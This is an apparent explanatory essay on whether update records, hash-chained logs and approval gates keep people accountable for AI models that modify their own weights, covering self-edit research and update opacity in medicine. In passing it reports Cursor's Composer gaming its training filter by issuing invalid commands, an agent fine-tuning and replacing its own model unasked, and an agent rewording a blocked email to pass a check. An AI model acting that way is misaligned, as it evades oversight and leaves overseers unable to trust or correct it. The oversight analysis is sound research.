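# Do update records keep people accountable for self-modifying AI?

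## How models change themselves and what an update record contains

An update record is the log entry for a single change to an AI model. It identifies the versions before and after the change, the data behind the change, the time, the test results, and the person or system that authorized it. Software developers have long kept similar histories of their code. AI models are a harder case because some of them can now write their own training data or rewrite their own weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. A model is self-modifying if its outputs or actions change the weights that it or its later copies will run on.

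*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it before release. CodeBot keeps learning from its users, and over six months it moves away from the version that passed. Suppose a similar assistant helps an intruder break into a hospital's computers, and investigators receive a log of every change to its weights since release. They can run each saved version to find the update after which the assistant began to give such help. The log lists the conversations behind that update and the employee listed as approving it. This doesn't settle whether anyone must answer for the break-in, because the employee may have approved a hundred updates that week based on a passing score, or a program may have given the approval.

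### How a model writes its own training data

Even a small language model contains billions of weights. Training sets them by gradient descent. A program shows the model some text, measures how much probability the model gave to the words that came next, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. Fine-tuning is a shorter run of the same process on a smaller set of examples, starting from a trained model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights in place and trains small added matrices, which developers can later merge into the model. People usually choose the examples. When the model writes the examples or the instructions for the update, its output is called a self-edit.

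The term comes from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), which describes SEAL, a system built to teach a model new facts and new kinds of puzzle. The procedure for facts is as follows.

1. The researchers give the model a short passage and ask it to list implications of the content.
2. The model writes the list. This is the self-edit, SE.
3. A program fine-tunes the model on the list. If θ stands for the old weights and θ′ for the new ones, then θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where SFT means supervised fine-tuning.
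4. The program removes the passage and puts questions about it to the updated model.
5. A self-edit earns a reward of 1 if the update improved the model's answers and 0 if it did not. In the experiments on facts, only the best of five candidate self-edits for each passage earned the reward.
6. The researchers fine-tune the model on the rewarded self-edits, so that it becomes more likely to write similar ones, and start again.

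SEAL has two loops, an inner one that updates the weights to incorporate a passage and an outer one that changes how the model writes self-edits. The outer loop takes a lot of compute. One round used 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage and three training runs per self-edit, so keeping 50 self-edits required 750 trial updates.

After two rounds of reinforcement, a model with 7 billion weights answered 47.0% of the questions correctly without seeing the passage. The untouched model scored 32.7%, and fine-tuning on the passage alone raised that only to 33.5%. Much of the gain came from having the model restate the passage, since self-edits written before any reinforcement gave 39.7%. The outer loop added the remaining 7.3 points and brought the model slightly above the 46.3% it reached on study material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When Zweiger and colleagues trained on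 200 passages at once, SEAL's accuracy was 43.8%.

In the puzzle experiment, the self-edit was a short settings file with no prose. The model filled in how to vary the example puzzles, how fast to train and for how many passes. After reinforcement, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct solution, up from 20%. That result comes from 40 self-edits for eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had picked because a model of this size could solve them under good settings. A configuration designed by people solved all eight.

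Successive self-edits also damaged earlier learning. As the model updated itself on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, though it never collapsed completely. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it complicates any later inquiry because an update can pass its own test while weakening something the test does not cover. The update that caused a failure may therefore be several entries earlier in the record than the last one before the harm.

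SEAL is self-modifying in a limited sense. The model writes the study material and, in the puzzle task, the training settings. People supply the passages, write the scoring rule and start the run, and every passage needs questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could draft those questions too, which would remove one of the points where a person decides what counts as an improvement.

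### Editing weights without training data

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, unlike SEAL, does not always leave something to record under "data used". The researchers gave an open model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to practice math problems and a programming session with access to its own weights. The session blocked gradients and every training routine, so any change to the weights had to come from code the model wrote. The model could run code, run itself up to 20 times, and read its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally for each piece of text.

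In one session, the model found that most of its answers hit the length limit, but 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared its hidden states on 20 finished answers with those on 20 that hit the limit and took the average difference as a direction, u. It then weakened that direction by 5% in two matrices of an early layer: W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW. Accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. In a later session, a simpler edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type and raised accuracy by 6.6 points.

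These edits used no training data. The practice problems helped to diagnose the fault and test the repair, and in the first case they also supplied the direction that the model weakened. A log designed around datasets would have an empty field for such an update, or a list of problems that a reader could easily mistake for training material. The code is the informative entry, and Fan and colleagues point out that anyone can read it, compare it with other edits and undo it "like a commit", a saved change in a software history. A one-line edit is far easier to inspect than thousands of generated sentences.

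The edits were easy to read, but that did not make them safe. In the later sessions, the model had to run a test on reserved problems before each submission, and then chose whether to submit or withdraw. It withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. A smaller model of the same family, with 9 billion weights and no such test, submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues want every new version that a model makes of itself to be evaluated for safety as well as skill, and they want a person to confirm it before anyone uses it.

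### Who applies updates in deployed products

As of December 2026, self-applied weight updates remain largely confined to research. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a frontier model's weights stay frozen once a company deploys it, and a user who praises an answer in a chat does not alter them. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues still described the normal practice as training a model once, freezing it and deploying it. There appears to be no public count of self-applied updates in products, and a company could run them without announcing it. A product also does not need a feature designed for such updates. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a controlled experiment in which a coding agent fine-tuned and replaced its own model without any instruction to do so.

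Staff usually make the updates, and AI now does part of the work. Anthropic's model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Leading here means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. This work shapes the next model but does not let the released one alter itself.

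Automated company pipelines come closer to self-modification. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its model Composer on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Software collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions, converts the reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests and deploys the new version if the scores hold up. Each cycle takes about five hours. Composer does not write its own lessons or decide when to learn, so this is an update by the company. The distinction is not sharp, though, because Composer's outputs affect what it learns from. At one stage the pipeline discarded any example that contained an invalid command, and Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training.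 The engineers noticed and began to count invalid commands as failures.

Most experience with update records therefore comes from changes that people or company software made. Applying that experience to updates a model applies to itself requires an inference, which is weakest when the model both wrote and judged the change.

### The fields of an update record

An update record should contain what an investigator would need to reconstruct the update. The table lists the fields for a SEAL update on a passage and for an edit of the kind Fan and colleagues describe.

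| Field | SEAL update | Edit written as code |
|---|---|---|
| Version before | Fingerprint of the weights before fine-tuning | Fingerprint of the weights that the session started from, and of the model then in use |
| Version after | Fingerprint of the fine-tuned weights | Fingerprint of the edited weights |
| Author of the change | The model that wrote the self-edit, and its version | The model that wrote the code, and its version |
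| Content of the change | Text of the self-edit and the training settings | The code and the matrices it alters |
| Data used | The passage and the model's list of implications | No training data; practice problems for diagnosis and testing |
| Time | Start of training and start of use | Time of submission and start of use |
| Test results | Scores on the new passage and on earlier ones | Answers that turned from wrong to right, and from right to wrong |
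| Authorization | The rule or person that accepted the update | The model's decision to submit, and the person who confirmed it, if anyone did |

The fingerprints are hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes. They matter because approvals apply to exact versions. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a released model comes with a benchmark report, a security review, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, and each refers to one specific set of numbers. After an update, they describe a model that is no longer in use.

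"Version before" can need two entries, one for the weights an update started from and one for the version it replaced. In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, each session began from the original weights, and each accepted edit replaced the previous one instead of adding to it. Anyone who assumed that each version built on the last would reconstruct a model that never existed. In SEAL's stream of passages, however, each update does build on the one before.

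The entries for tests and authorization need to record more than whether an update passed. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) adds an approval gate to SEAL, a check that an update must pass before it goes live. The gate measures how much a self-edit makes the model forget, f, against a budget, ε. If f ≤ ε, the update goes through in full. Otherwise the program searches for the largest fraction α of the update that stays within the budget, and rejects the update if even the smallest permitted fraction exceeds it. One version of the gate allowed a 7% loss in accuracy on earlier questions.

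A record of such an update has to include the measure, the budget, the score, the fraction and the decision. Without the fraction, an investigator who repeated the training from the logged self-edit would get different weights from those in use. The choice of measure matters too, because Hoy and Celik compared gates based on accuracy, on the model's confidence and on the overall shift in its outputs, and found that models which had shifted by similar amounts differed in accuracy. With these entries, a reviewer can judge whether the evidence available at the time justified putting the update into use.

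### What accountability requires

Accountability is a relation between parties, so an update record cannot provide it alone. This view usually draws on a 2007 account by the political scientist Mark Bovens, who was concerned that the European Union's new public authorities lacked adequate accountability arrangements. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes his view that an actor is accountable when it has an enforceable duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can question the actor, pass judgment and possibly impose sanctions. The paper applies this definition to machine learning in general. The definition also fits self-modifying models fairly well, because its terms don't depend on what produced the change.

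In the case of the coding assistant, the actor could be the company that released it, the employee who approved the update, or the hospital that kept using it. Cooper and colleagues note that an actor need not have caused the harm directly, since a society may designate those who can afford to pay or are in a position to give an explanation. The forum could be a court, a regulator or a body that represents the patients. The conduct in question might be the decision to let the assistant learn from strangers, rather than the approval of one update among hundreds. Consequences could include damages, a fine or an order to withdraw the product. An update record can supply evidence of the conduct and often of the actor's identity, but it cannot create a forum or give one the power to punish.

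Even as evidence, an update record may provide less than it seems to, because traceability, explanation and control are separate. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which data, versions and decisions led to the model in use. An explanation is an account of why the model behaves as it does, or why an update changed its behavior. Control is the ability to stop or reverse an update.

A repair experiment by Fan and colleagues shows that tracing a change, explaining it and controlling it are separate things. The researchers overwrote part of one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model with random noise, and its accuracy fell from 58.5% to zero. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt. The model wrote code that capped extreme values in 20 matrices, and accuracy recovered to 33.0%. The code makes every altered number traceable, but it doesn't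 show which of the 20 changes restored accuracy. To learn that, Fan and colleagues had to test the changes separately. Capping the damaged matrix alone brought accuracy to 55.0%, higher than the full repair, while the other 19 changes alone left the copy broken. These results begin to explain the repair. Control would have required someone who could see the 33.0% score and decline to put the repaired copy into use, but the log would not show whether such a person existed.

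### Four positions

Supporters of update records argue that a complete log that nobody can alter unnoticed preserves accountability by tying every change to a decision someone made. One example is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before. Critics reply that a list of changes does not explain them, so users still cannot say why a new version answers the same input differently from the old one, a problem called update opacity. Others argue that accountability depends on control, and that nobody can properly answer for an update unless somebody had both the authority to refuse it and the ability to understand it. Philosophers and lawyers also dispute whether anyone is responsible for what a learning machine does after release. Some see a gap in responsibility that no record can fill, while others hold that the people who built, sold or used the machine remain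 answerable.

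## The view that update records preserve accountability

Supporters of update records hold that people can answer for a system they cannot fully explain, as long as others can reconstruct what those people did, knew and approved. A medical hearing can already find a surgeon negligent without fully explaining why the patient's body reacted as it did, because the hearing examines the surgeon's decisions. On this view, an update record lets investigators examine the decisions people made about a self-modifying model, just as a patient's notes let a hearing examine the surgeon's.

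### Judging decisions when nobody can explain the mechanism

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll has developed this view in several works. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll calls for an account of how a system worked, how people built it and what they built it to do, which must make the system's behavior understandable. A log of versions, data and approvals meets only part of that demand, because it can omit the system's purpose and people's reasons for their decisions.

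Kroll's *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) explains why reasons matter. An organization that puts software to use has decided, at least informally, that the software is good enough for some purpose. That decision rests on assumptions, tests and a choice among alternatives. Others can demand to see and judge these, even if nobody can trace how the system produced a particular output. If the organization had no good grounds for its decision, using the system was malpractice, and the system's complexity is no excuse. For example, a lender's model might learn that well-dressed applicants repay their loans. Reviewers can reject the model without an explanation of each score, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. Kroll also warns that explanations can mislead, since a system can give a plausible one for a wrong answer.

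Accountability also does not require a rule written in advance. In *Accountability in Computer Systems* (2020), Kroll describes it as answerability, and records as the "accounts" that make it workable. An overseer can examine what happened and judge afterwards whether the conduct was acceptable. This suits self-modifying models, because nobody can list beforehand every change a model should not make to itself.

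The same work contains a warning about purely technical records. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself shortly after launch, at a direct cost of about $370 million. Investigators traced the failure to a subroutine that tried to fit a large number into a format too small for it. But they held no individual or team directly responsible, because programmers, designers, testers and managers could each have caught the error and none did. Kroll suggests making leaders explicitly answerable for such projects, or otherwise deciding in advance who is responsible for what. An update record would therefore need to name who is responsible for each decision before anything goes wrong.

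Kroll was writing about software that people design. When a model writes its own training data, there may be no human reason for a particular change, so the argument has to apply instead to the people who wrote the scoring rule, set the limits and let the model update itself. They remain answerable, but for a much broader decision. A reviewer would have to ask what evidence they had that the process would stay safe over hundreds of updates. Kroll recognizes part of this difficulty, noting that when people leave the details of a rule to an AI system, those details don't get even the basic checks that a rule written by engineers would receive.

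### What a bank's log would contain

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) turns the principle into a design for a log. The log records people's decisions in the same sequence as technical events such as training runs and releases. It has three kinds of decision entry. An approval permits an action, such as using a dataset or releasing a version. A waiver permits a departure from a normal safeguard, within limits of time or scope. In an attestation, someone vouches for a statement, such as that the evaluation was complete. Each entry names the person who made the decision and gives the reason, the versions it covers, any conditions and the supporting documents.

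Their main example is a hypothetical bank whose assistant, BankGPT, answers customers' questions about mortgages. The bank buys a general model, fine-tunes it on old customer service transcripts and releases it to some customers. Months later, a customer follows the assistant's advice and then learns from the bank's loan assessors that the recommended mortgage does not suit the customer's income. The bank opens a review. The table lists the reviewers' questions and the entries where they would find the answers.

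| Question | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| Which version was the customer using? | Release entry, with the model, the channel and the time |
| Which customers could use it by then? | Rollout entries, which show each expansion |
| What had the bank trained it on, and how well did it perform? | Fine-tuning and evaluation entries, with the dataset's version |
| What instructions and settings were active? | Configuration entries |
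| Who allowed the release, and on what grounds? | Approval, with its owner, reason and conditions |
| Did anyone set aside a normal check? | Waiver, with its limits |
| Has anyone altered the log since? | Fingerprints of this entry and the one before |

Suppose the approval covered only general explanations of the bank's products, and a manager later signed a waiver that let the assistant recommend specific mortgages before testing was complete. The reviewers would know from the record whom to question and what to ask. They could also see the reason the manager gave at the time, which is harder to embellish later than a memory.

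The log would not show why the assistant gave this customer bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues expect the bank to find that out by analyzing other logs and interviewing staff, and they write that audit trails provide traceability "but not causal explanation". They built a small open-source program to show that such logging is practical. They leave it to future field experiments to test whether having a log changes how developers behave, so the case for accountability rests so far on the design and on invented scenarios.

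The bank's staff make BankGPT's updates, so applying the design to updates a model makes to itself is an inference. The log's "actor" field could name the model, but a model cannot appear before a regulator and justify itself, so the log would need to name a person responsible for the decision. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk uses could require an approval entry before any release entry. This rule would guarantee that the log names a person, though that person may have approved the update without understanding it.

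### How a hash chain exposes later changes

A log is weak evidence if the organization under investigation can rewrite it. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, addresses this for models that update their own weights while in use, so the analysis applies directly to self-modification. The proposed log is a hash chain:

h₀ = Hash(W₀)

hₜ = Hash(Wₜ ∥ hₜ₋₁ ∥ Hash(Bₜ))

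Here Wₜ denotes the weights after update t, Bₜ the batch of data used for that update, and ∥ joining pieces end to end. Each fingerprint, hₜ, therefore depends on the new weights, the previous fingerprint and the data.

A toy example with three updates shows the effect. The model has a single weight, W, and each batch of data has a two-digit code, b. The starting model's fingerprint is the last two digits of 7W. After each update, the new fingerprint is the last two digits of 7W + 3h + b, where h is the previous fingerprint. After the third update, an employee who wants to hide what the second update did changes the weight recorded for it in the log from 19 to 18.

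| Entry | Weight | Data code | Original fingerprint | Recomputed after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | None | 84 | 84 |
| Update 1 | 15 | 41 | 98 | 98 |
| Update 2 | 19, altered to 18 | 28 | 55 | 48 |
| Update 3 | 24 | 62 | 95 | 74 |

If the employee changes only the weight, anyone who recomputes the second fingerprint gets 48 but finds 55 in the log. If the employee also replaces 55 with 48, the third entry no longer fits. If the employee then replaces 95 with 74, the whole log is consistent again, and only someone outside the company who already has the number 95 can detect the change. Nagaraj gives this role to an independent validator, who receives the fingerprints as the company produces them.

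The toy formula is easy to cheat, because many combinations of weight and data give the same two digits. A real hash function produces a much longer code, and finding a second input that gives the same code is not feasible in practice. When Nagaraj added 0.01 to the weights recorded for the third of ten updates in a demonstration, all eight fingerprints from that point on changed.

An intact chain proves that nobody has altered the fingerprinted material since the validator received the latest fingerprint, but not that an entry was true when the company wrote it. If the employee had entered 18 at the start, every fingerprint would still have matched. An intact chain also doesn't show that an update was wise, since a reckless change produces as good a fingerprint as a careful one. The first half of Nagaraj's paper assumes that the company reports honestly. The second half drops that assumption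 and proves that some changes escape this kind of monitoring.

The formula also leaves out the approver's name, the reason and the time. It covers the weights and data, but someone could replace one name with another without changing any fingerprint. The program that Ojewale and colleagues wrote fingerprints the whole entry, including those details. A log needs that wider coverage to hold people to account, even if it also contains technical measurements.

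### What a verifier has to keep

To recompute hₜ, a verifier needs the complete weights, the previous fingerprint and the fingerprint of the data. Nagaraj says current models have between a billion and a trillion weights and calls storing or transmitting every version infeasible. Nagaraj also says a validator need only check the latest fingerprint to certify the whole history. This is true only if the validator is just comparing the fingerprint received earlier with the one the company presents now. Confirming that a claimed series of updates leads to that fingerprint requires the weights at every step.

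How serious this is depends on how often the model changes. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes. If it changed every five hours, as Cursor's Composer does, a year of versions would take up about 95 terabytes, which a company could store. If it changed every second, each day's versions would take up almost 4.7 petabytes.

Using Hash(Wₜ) in place of Wₜ in each entry would let the verifier check every link with a few short codes per update and ask for the full weights only when it suspected a particular version. Somebody would still need to have saved that version or be able to rebuild it by starting from an earlier copy and repeating the training with the same data, settings and random numbers. The rebuilt weights would have to match exactly, because a difference in one weight changes the hash. Kroll argues that engineers can make any computer system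 reproducible and that failing to do so where it matters is malpractice. But reproducing updates based on conversations with users would mean keeping the conversations, and privacy rules may require the company to delete them. Edits that a model writes as code, like those in Fan and colleagues' experiments, are much easier to repeat.

### Recording how far behavior moved

Fingerprints don't show the size of a change, because a tiny adjustment and a complete replacement of the model both produce an unrelated code. Logging the distance between the old weights and the new ones wouldn't reliably show how much the model's output changed, because some weights affect the output far more than others. Nagaraj tested this on a toy model with 24 weights by making pairs of changes of exactly equal size in different directions. On average, one change in each pair shifted the model's output probabilities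 2.3 times as much as the other, but a log of distances would have recorded the same value for both. The ratio would differ in another model.

Nagaraj's log therefore includes behavioral divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities moved on a fixed set of inputs:

δₜ = Σᵢ Σ_y pₜ₋₁(y | xᵢ) · log [ pₜ₋₁(y | xᵢ) / pₜ(y | xᵢ) ]

For each input xᵢ and each possible output y, the formula compares the probability before the update, pₜ₋₁, with the probability after it, pₜ. The result is zero if no probability on the fixed set has changed.

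Suppose the only input is a request for malware, and the three updates in the toy chain lower the probability of a refusal from 90% to 80%, then 70%, then 60%. With natural logarithms, the three divergences are 0.037, 0.026 and 0.022, which add up to 0.084. The divergence between the original and final versions is 0.226, more than twice that sum. The sum is too low because the measure grows roughly with the square of a change, so many small steps add up to less than one large step to the same place. Nagaraj cautions that the running total is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how far a model has moved from the version that the validator approved. A reviewer who saw only the three small numbers might reasonably have passed each update, so the record should also include a comparison with the approved version. This comparison is possible because the fixed set includes that version's output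 probabilities.

To keep the log short, Nagaraj also proposes adding an entry only after the running total has grown by a set amount since the last one. Across 500 simulated updates, a slowly learning model produced 29 entries and a faster one produced 128. Each of the slow model's entries covered about 17 updates, so an investigator could trace a harmful change to a group of updates but perhaps not to a single one. A person who had approved only some of that group could then plausibly deny responsibility.

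### What a record needs to settle who was responsible

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that to reach a verdict that will stand up to challenge, an auditor must be able to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. If any of these is missing, the verdict is incomplete or unreliable. They studied AI agents, which use tools to do things like send emails or query databases, so applying their findings to weight updates is an inference.

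Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on information that no relevant log entry contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the system complied, however many events it holds. For example, a policy might require a person to approve every self-edit before it goes live. If the log gives the time of release but not the time of approval, nobody can tell from it whether any update complied. Investigators cannot add the missing field afterwards, so a log's designers have to anticipate what a court or regulator will want to know.

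Context matters because a log of successes can hide how they came about. In one of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A log with only the final email would make this look routine. Similarly, a model might submit several versions of a self-edit before one passes the approval gate. A reviewer would need a record of the rejected versions to examine whether the last one was safer or merely better at passing.

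Responsibility is often the hardest part to recover. In another example, one agent delegates a task to a second, which uses an outside company's add-on to obtain sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's request but not who started the task or that the agent chose the add-on while running. The equivalent for a self-edit would be an entry that names the program that ran the training but omits the model version that wrote the material, the conversations that prompted it and the employee who set the scoring rule. Nian and colleagues report that their tool could intercept an agent's actions and write signed, chained records with a typical delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It captured the immediate actor but only part of the chain of delegation. Protecting a record from tampering appears to be easier than tracing an action back to the people who initiated it. Nian and colleagues have not yet fully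 audited a deployed system.

For Nian and colleagues, accountability means being able to determine whether a system complied and to assign responsibility. Bovens's definition also requires a forum that can impose consequences. Kroll concedes the same limit, noting that good audit data may change nothing if the authorities fail to act on it.

A named approver may still avoid blame if the approval does not identify what they approved. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, distinguishes between knowing where a version came from, how it relates to other versions and tests, and whether the evidence available at the time justified its release. Only a check of the last kind can refuse an update. The check succeeds only if the tests examined the exact version that goes live and someone entitled to approve that version did so in the right order relative to the evidence. Azarang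 describes a software pipeline that had an automatic gate and a set of tests but still authorized a release when the field identifying the tested version was empty in all fourteen evidence records. Developers of a self-modifying model would have to renew the tests and the approval after every update, or define in advance which changes an earlier approval covers.

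## The view that a record of changes does not explain them

Critics of the supporters' view argue that a hospital could keep a flawless update record, with every approval tied to the exact version it covered, and its doctors might still be unable to say why their diagnostic system has started to give different advice. A doctor has to decide within minutes whether to follow the system and, if something goes wrong, may have to justify that decision to an investigator who can study the log for months.

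### One set of symptoms, two diagnoses

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley gives an example in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025). A doctor enters three findings, a, b and c, into an AI system, which returns diagnosis x. The doctor accepts it and treats the patient. The developer then updates the system. A second patient arrives with the same symptoms and the same relevant medical history. The doctor enters a, b and c again and gets diagnosis y.

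The newer version is not always better. Retraining on additional data sometimes lowers a model's accuracy, overall or for one group of patients, and changing only the order of the training examples can produce a substantially different model. If two hospitals update their copies of a model on local data, a doctor who works at both may also get conflicting outputs from the two copies, and each copy would need its own record.

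This is update opacity, which Hatherley defines as a problem where even experts who inspect the model cannot say why, in general, the same input produces a different output after an update. It is narrower than the complaint that nobody can follow how a large model gets from an input to an output, because it concerns the difference between two versions. Hatherley has in mind updates that developers make, but the definition doesn't depend on who made the change, so it also fits a model that updates itself.

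With a complete log and the saved versions of the model, an engineer could confirm that the update changed the diagnosis from x to y. But that gives the doctor no reason to prefer either diagnosis. The log might list ten thousand new cases used in the retraining without showing which ones affected this diagnosis, and experiments on what models learn from data suggest that reading them all might not help.

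An explanation of the current version doesn't answer the question either. Many diagnostic tools can produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. If the map for y highlights a shadow on the lung, it suggests that the shadow influenced y. It doesn't show whether the earlier version missed the shadow or detected it and gave it less weight. Such explanations are also only approximations that a separate method produces afterwards. Hatherley cites a study in which they looked reassuring even for untrained models.

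Some readers will suspect a double standard, since specialists change their minds and committees revise medical guidelines without telling every doctor why. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions, that small updates can change a model's answers dramatically, and that one system may influence millions of decisions. The first point applies better to a colleague than to a distant committee, and Hatherley accepts that unexplained changes to guidance on protective equipment confused doctors early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A language model can also answer questions, but when a user asks why its advice has changed, the new version responds, and nothing guarantees that its answer describes how the old version worked.

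### Whether users notice an update and adapt to it

People learn by experience when to rely on a system. A radiologist might discover that it is excellent on hip fractures and poor on children's wrists. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how changes to the system affect this knowledge. According to Hatherley, they found that updates disrupted users' sense of when to trust the system. The joint performance of users and system dropped steeply, then recovered as users learned how the new version behaved.

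Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

Suppose the old version is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 850. If the new version gets 720 of the original 800 right, C is 720/800, or 0.90. Accuracy has risen by five percentage points, but the new version makes 80 new errors, all in cases where users had good reason to trust the system. On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that the learning methods then in use did not produce compatible updates.

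Later work suggests that users may not even notice an update. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to search a database of American Civil War portraits for other photographs of the same person. Each participant completed eight rounds, and each round used one of two Microsoft facial recognition models, from 2017 and 2021, chosen at random. From the second round on, participants had to say whether the model had changed. They were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. They reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it had not.

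The two models differed greatly. On average the old one returned 378 results per search and the new one 20, and participants could see the counts. They rated the new model as more accurate, so they noticed better results without recognizing that a different model had produced them. The portrait usually changed between rounds too, which made it hard to tell whether the model or the photograph had caused a difference. A doctor who sees many similar cases might be better at recognizing an update, and a simple notice would tell users that one had occurred.

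A record of changes would not tell users how to adjust to them. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants bet on whether an AI system's answers were correct. After the researchers inserted between one and nine wrong answers expressed with high confidence, participants became worse at judging when the system was right. Their judgment began to improve again about 25 examples later, but they still bet less than they should have. The experiment simulated a lapse rather than an update. If people need a similar number of cases to learn how a new version behaves, a doctor could never catch up with a model that keeps changing before the doctor has seen that many. That is the main reason to expect more trouble from self-modifying models, although none of these experiments tested one.

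### Three remedies

Hatherley considers three remedies aimed at update opacity itself. One is a bi-factual explanation, which compares two actual outputs. It would explain why this version gave y for this patient when the last version gave x for a patient just like this one. Most existing tools instead answer hypothetical questions, such as what income would have secured a loan. Hatherley found little work on explanations that compare versions, and expects them to share the weaknesses of other after-the-fact explanations. They would only approximate how the model's processing changed, and they could make a busy doctor overconfident.

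Showing people how two versions behave is easier than explaining why they differ, and it can help. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct the moves of a simple agent that collected colored balls and avoided lava on a grid. A program then selected a new version to fit the corrections, and most participants could accept or reject it after watching both versions play. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who watched the versions on the board they had just corrected judged the update correctly 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who watched them on a board chosen to bring out the difference. Yet the first group was more satisfied that the demonstration showed how its feedback had changed the agent, so people can be more satisfied with a demonstration that helps them less.

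The program could choose a revealing board because Solomon and colleagues had set a score for every ball, step and patch of lava. Medicine often has no such score, but the result still suggests that saved versions could be useful outside investigations. A hospital could run the old and new versions on the same cases and show doctors where their outputs differ.

Another remedy is continuous reporting, in which the developer issues a card with each update. The card would list new test results, changes in the training data, known weaknesses, and whether the system diagnoses a condition more readily than before. Hatherley doubts that anyone could keep this up for a system that changes every other day. Cursor's Composer, at one update every five hours, would need about 1,750 cards a year. Software could fill in the cards from the update record, but doctors would still have to read them. The cards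 would also describe the model in general rather than explain one patient's diagnosis.

The remaining remedy is to constrain updates so that they stay compatible with what users have learned. Bansal and colleagues propose a training objective that penalizes new errors by an amount developers can choose. The heavier the penalty, the smaller the gain in accuracy tends to be. Identifying new errors also requires agreed right answers, which do not always exist. Doctors, for example, have no universally accepted definition of sepsis.

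Compatibility is the easiest of the three to carry over to self-applied updates, because a program can calculate the score without anyone reading anything. It resembles the forgetting budget that Hoy and Celik added to SEAL, but a budget based on overall accuracy could miss 80 new errors if the update corrected 80 old ones. A compatibility check limits how many unexpected errors users face but does not explain the ones that get through. Hatherley concludes that, until better remedies exist, hospitals and others who make high-stakes decisions may often do best to choose models simple enough to understand. Anyone using a language model with billions of weights would have to replace it to follow this advice.

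### Telling users only what matters

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) treats the problem as one of getting the right information to the right person. This can fail in three ways. The information may not exist in a usable form, because nobody logged the change. It may exist but be out of reach, in technical files or another department, when a clinician needs it. Or the clinician may receive it in a form too technical, detailed or abstract to act on. A good update record prevents only the first failure.

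Publishing every change would make the third one worse. A clinician gains nothing from learning that overnight retraining shifted some weights, and a hundred such notices could bury the one that matters. Silence would leave users relying on outdated experience, and a ban on updates would leave the model behind as patients and equipment change. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose a threshold. The provider keeps a list of measurements, m, that together describe whether the system is working properly. If an update takes them outside the range that assessors approved, the provider must go back for reassessment or withdraw the update. Within that range, the provider tells users about the update at time tᵢ if

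Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here t₀ is the time of release, Δ measures how much the system has changed since then, and ε is the largest change that can go unannounced. The simplest choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute differences between the measurements.

They apply the rule to an invented system for emergency stroke care, which reads brain scans and recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist center, or waiting and reassessing. After eight months, new software on the hospitals' scanners alters the images, so the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Overall performance improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate strokes, and experienced staff notice different patterns overnight. The case includes no figures, so the table uses illustrative ones, with ε set at 0.10.

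| Measurement | At release | After the update | After a later update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| False alarm rate | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Transfer rate, over-75s with moderate strokes | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Total difference from release | 0 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Notice to users | None | Yes | No |

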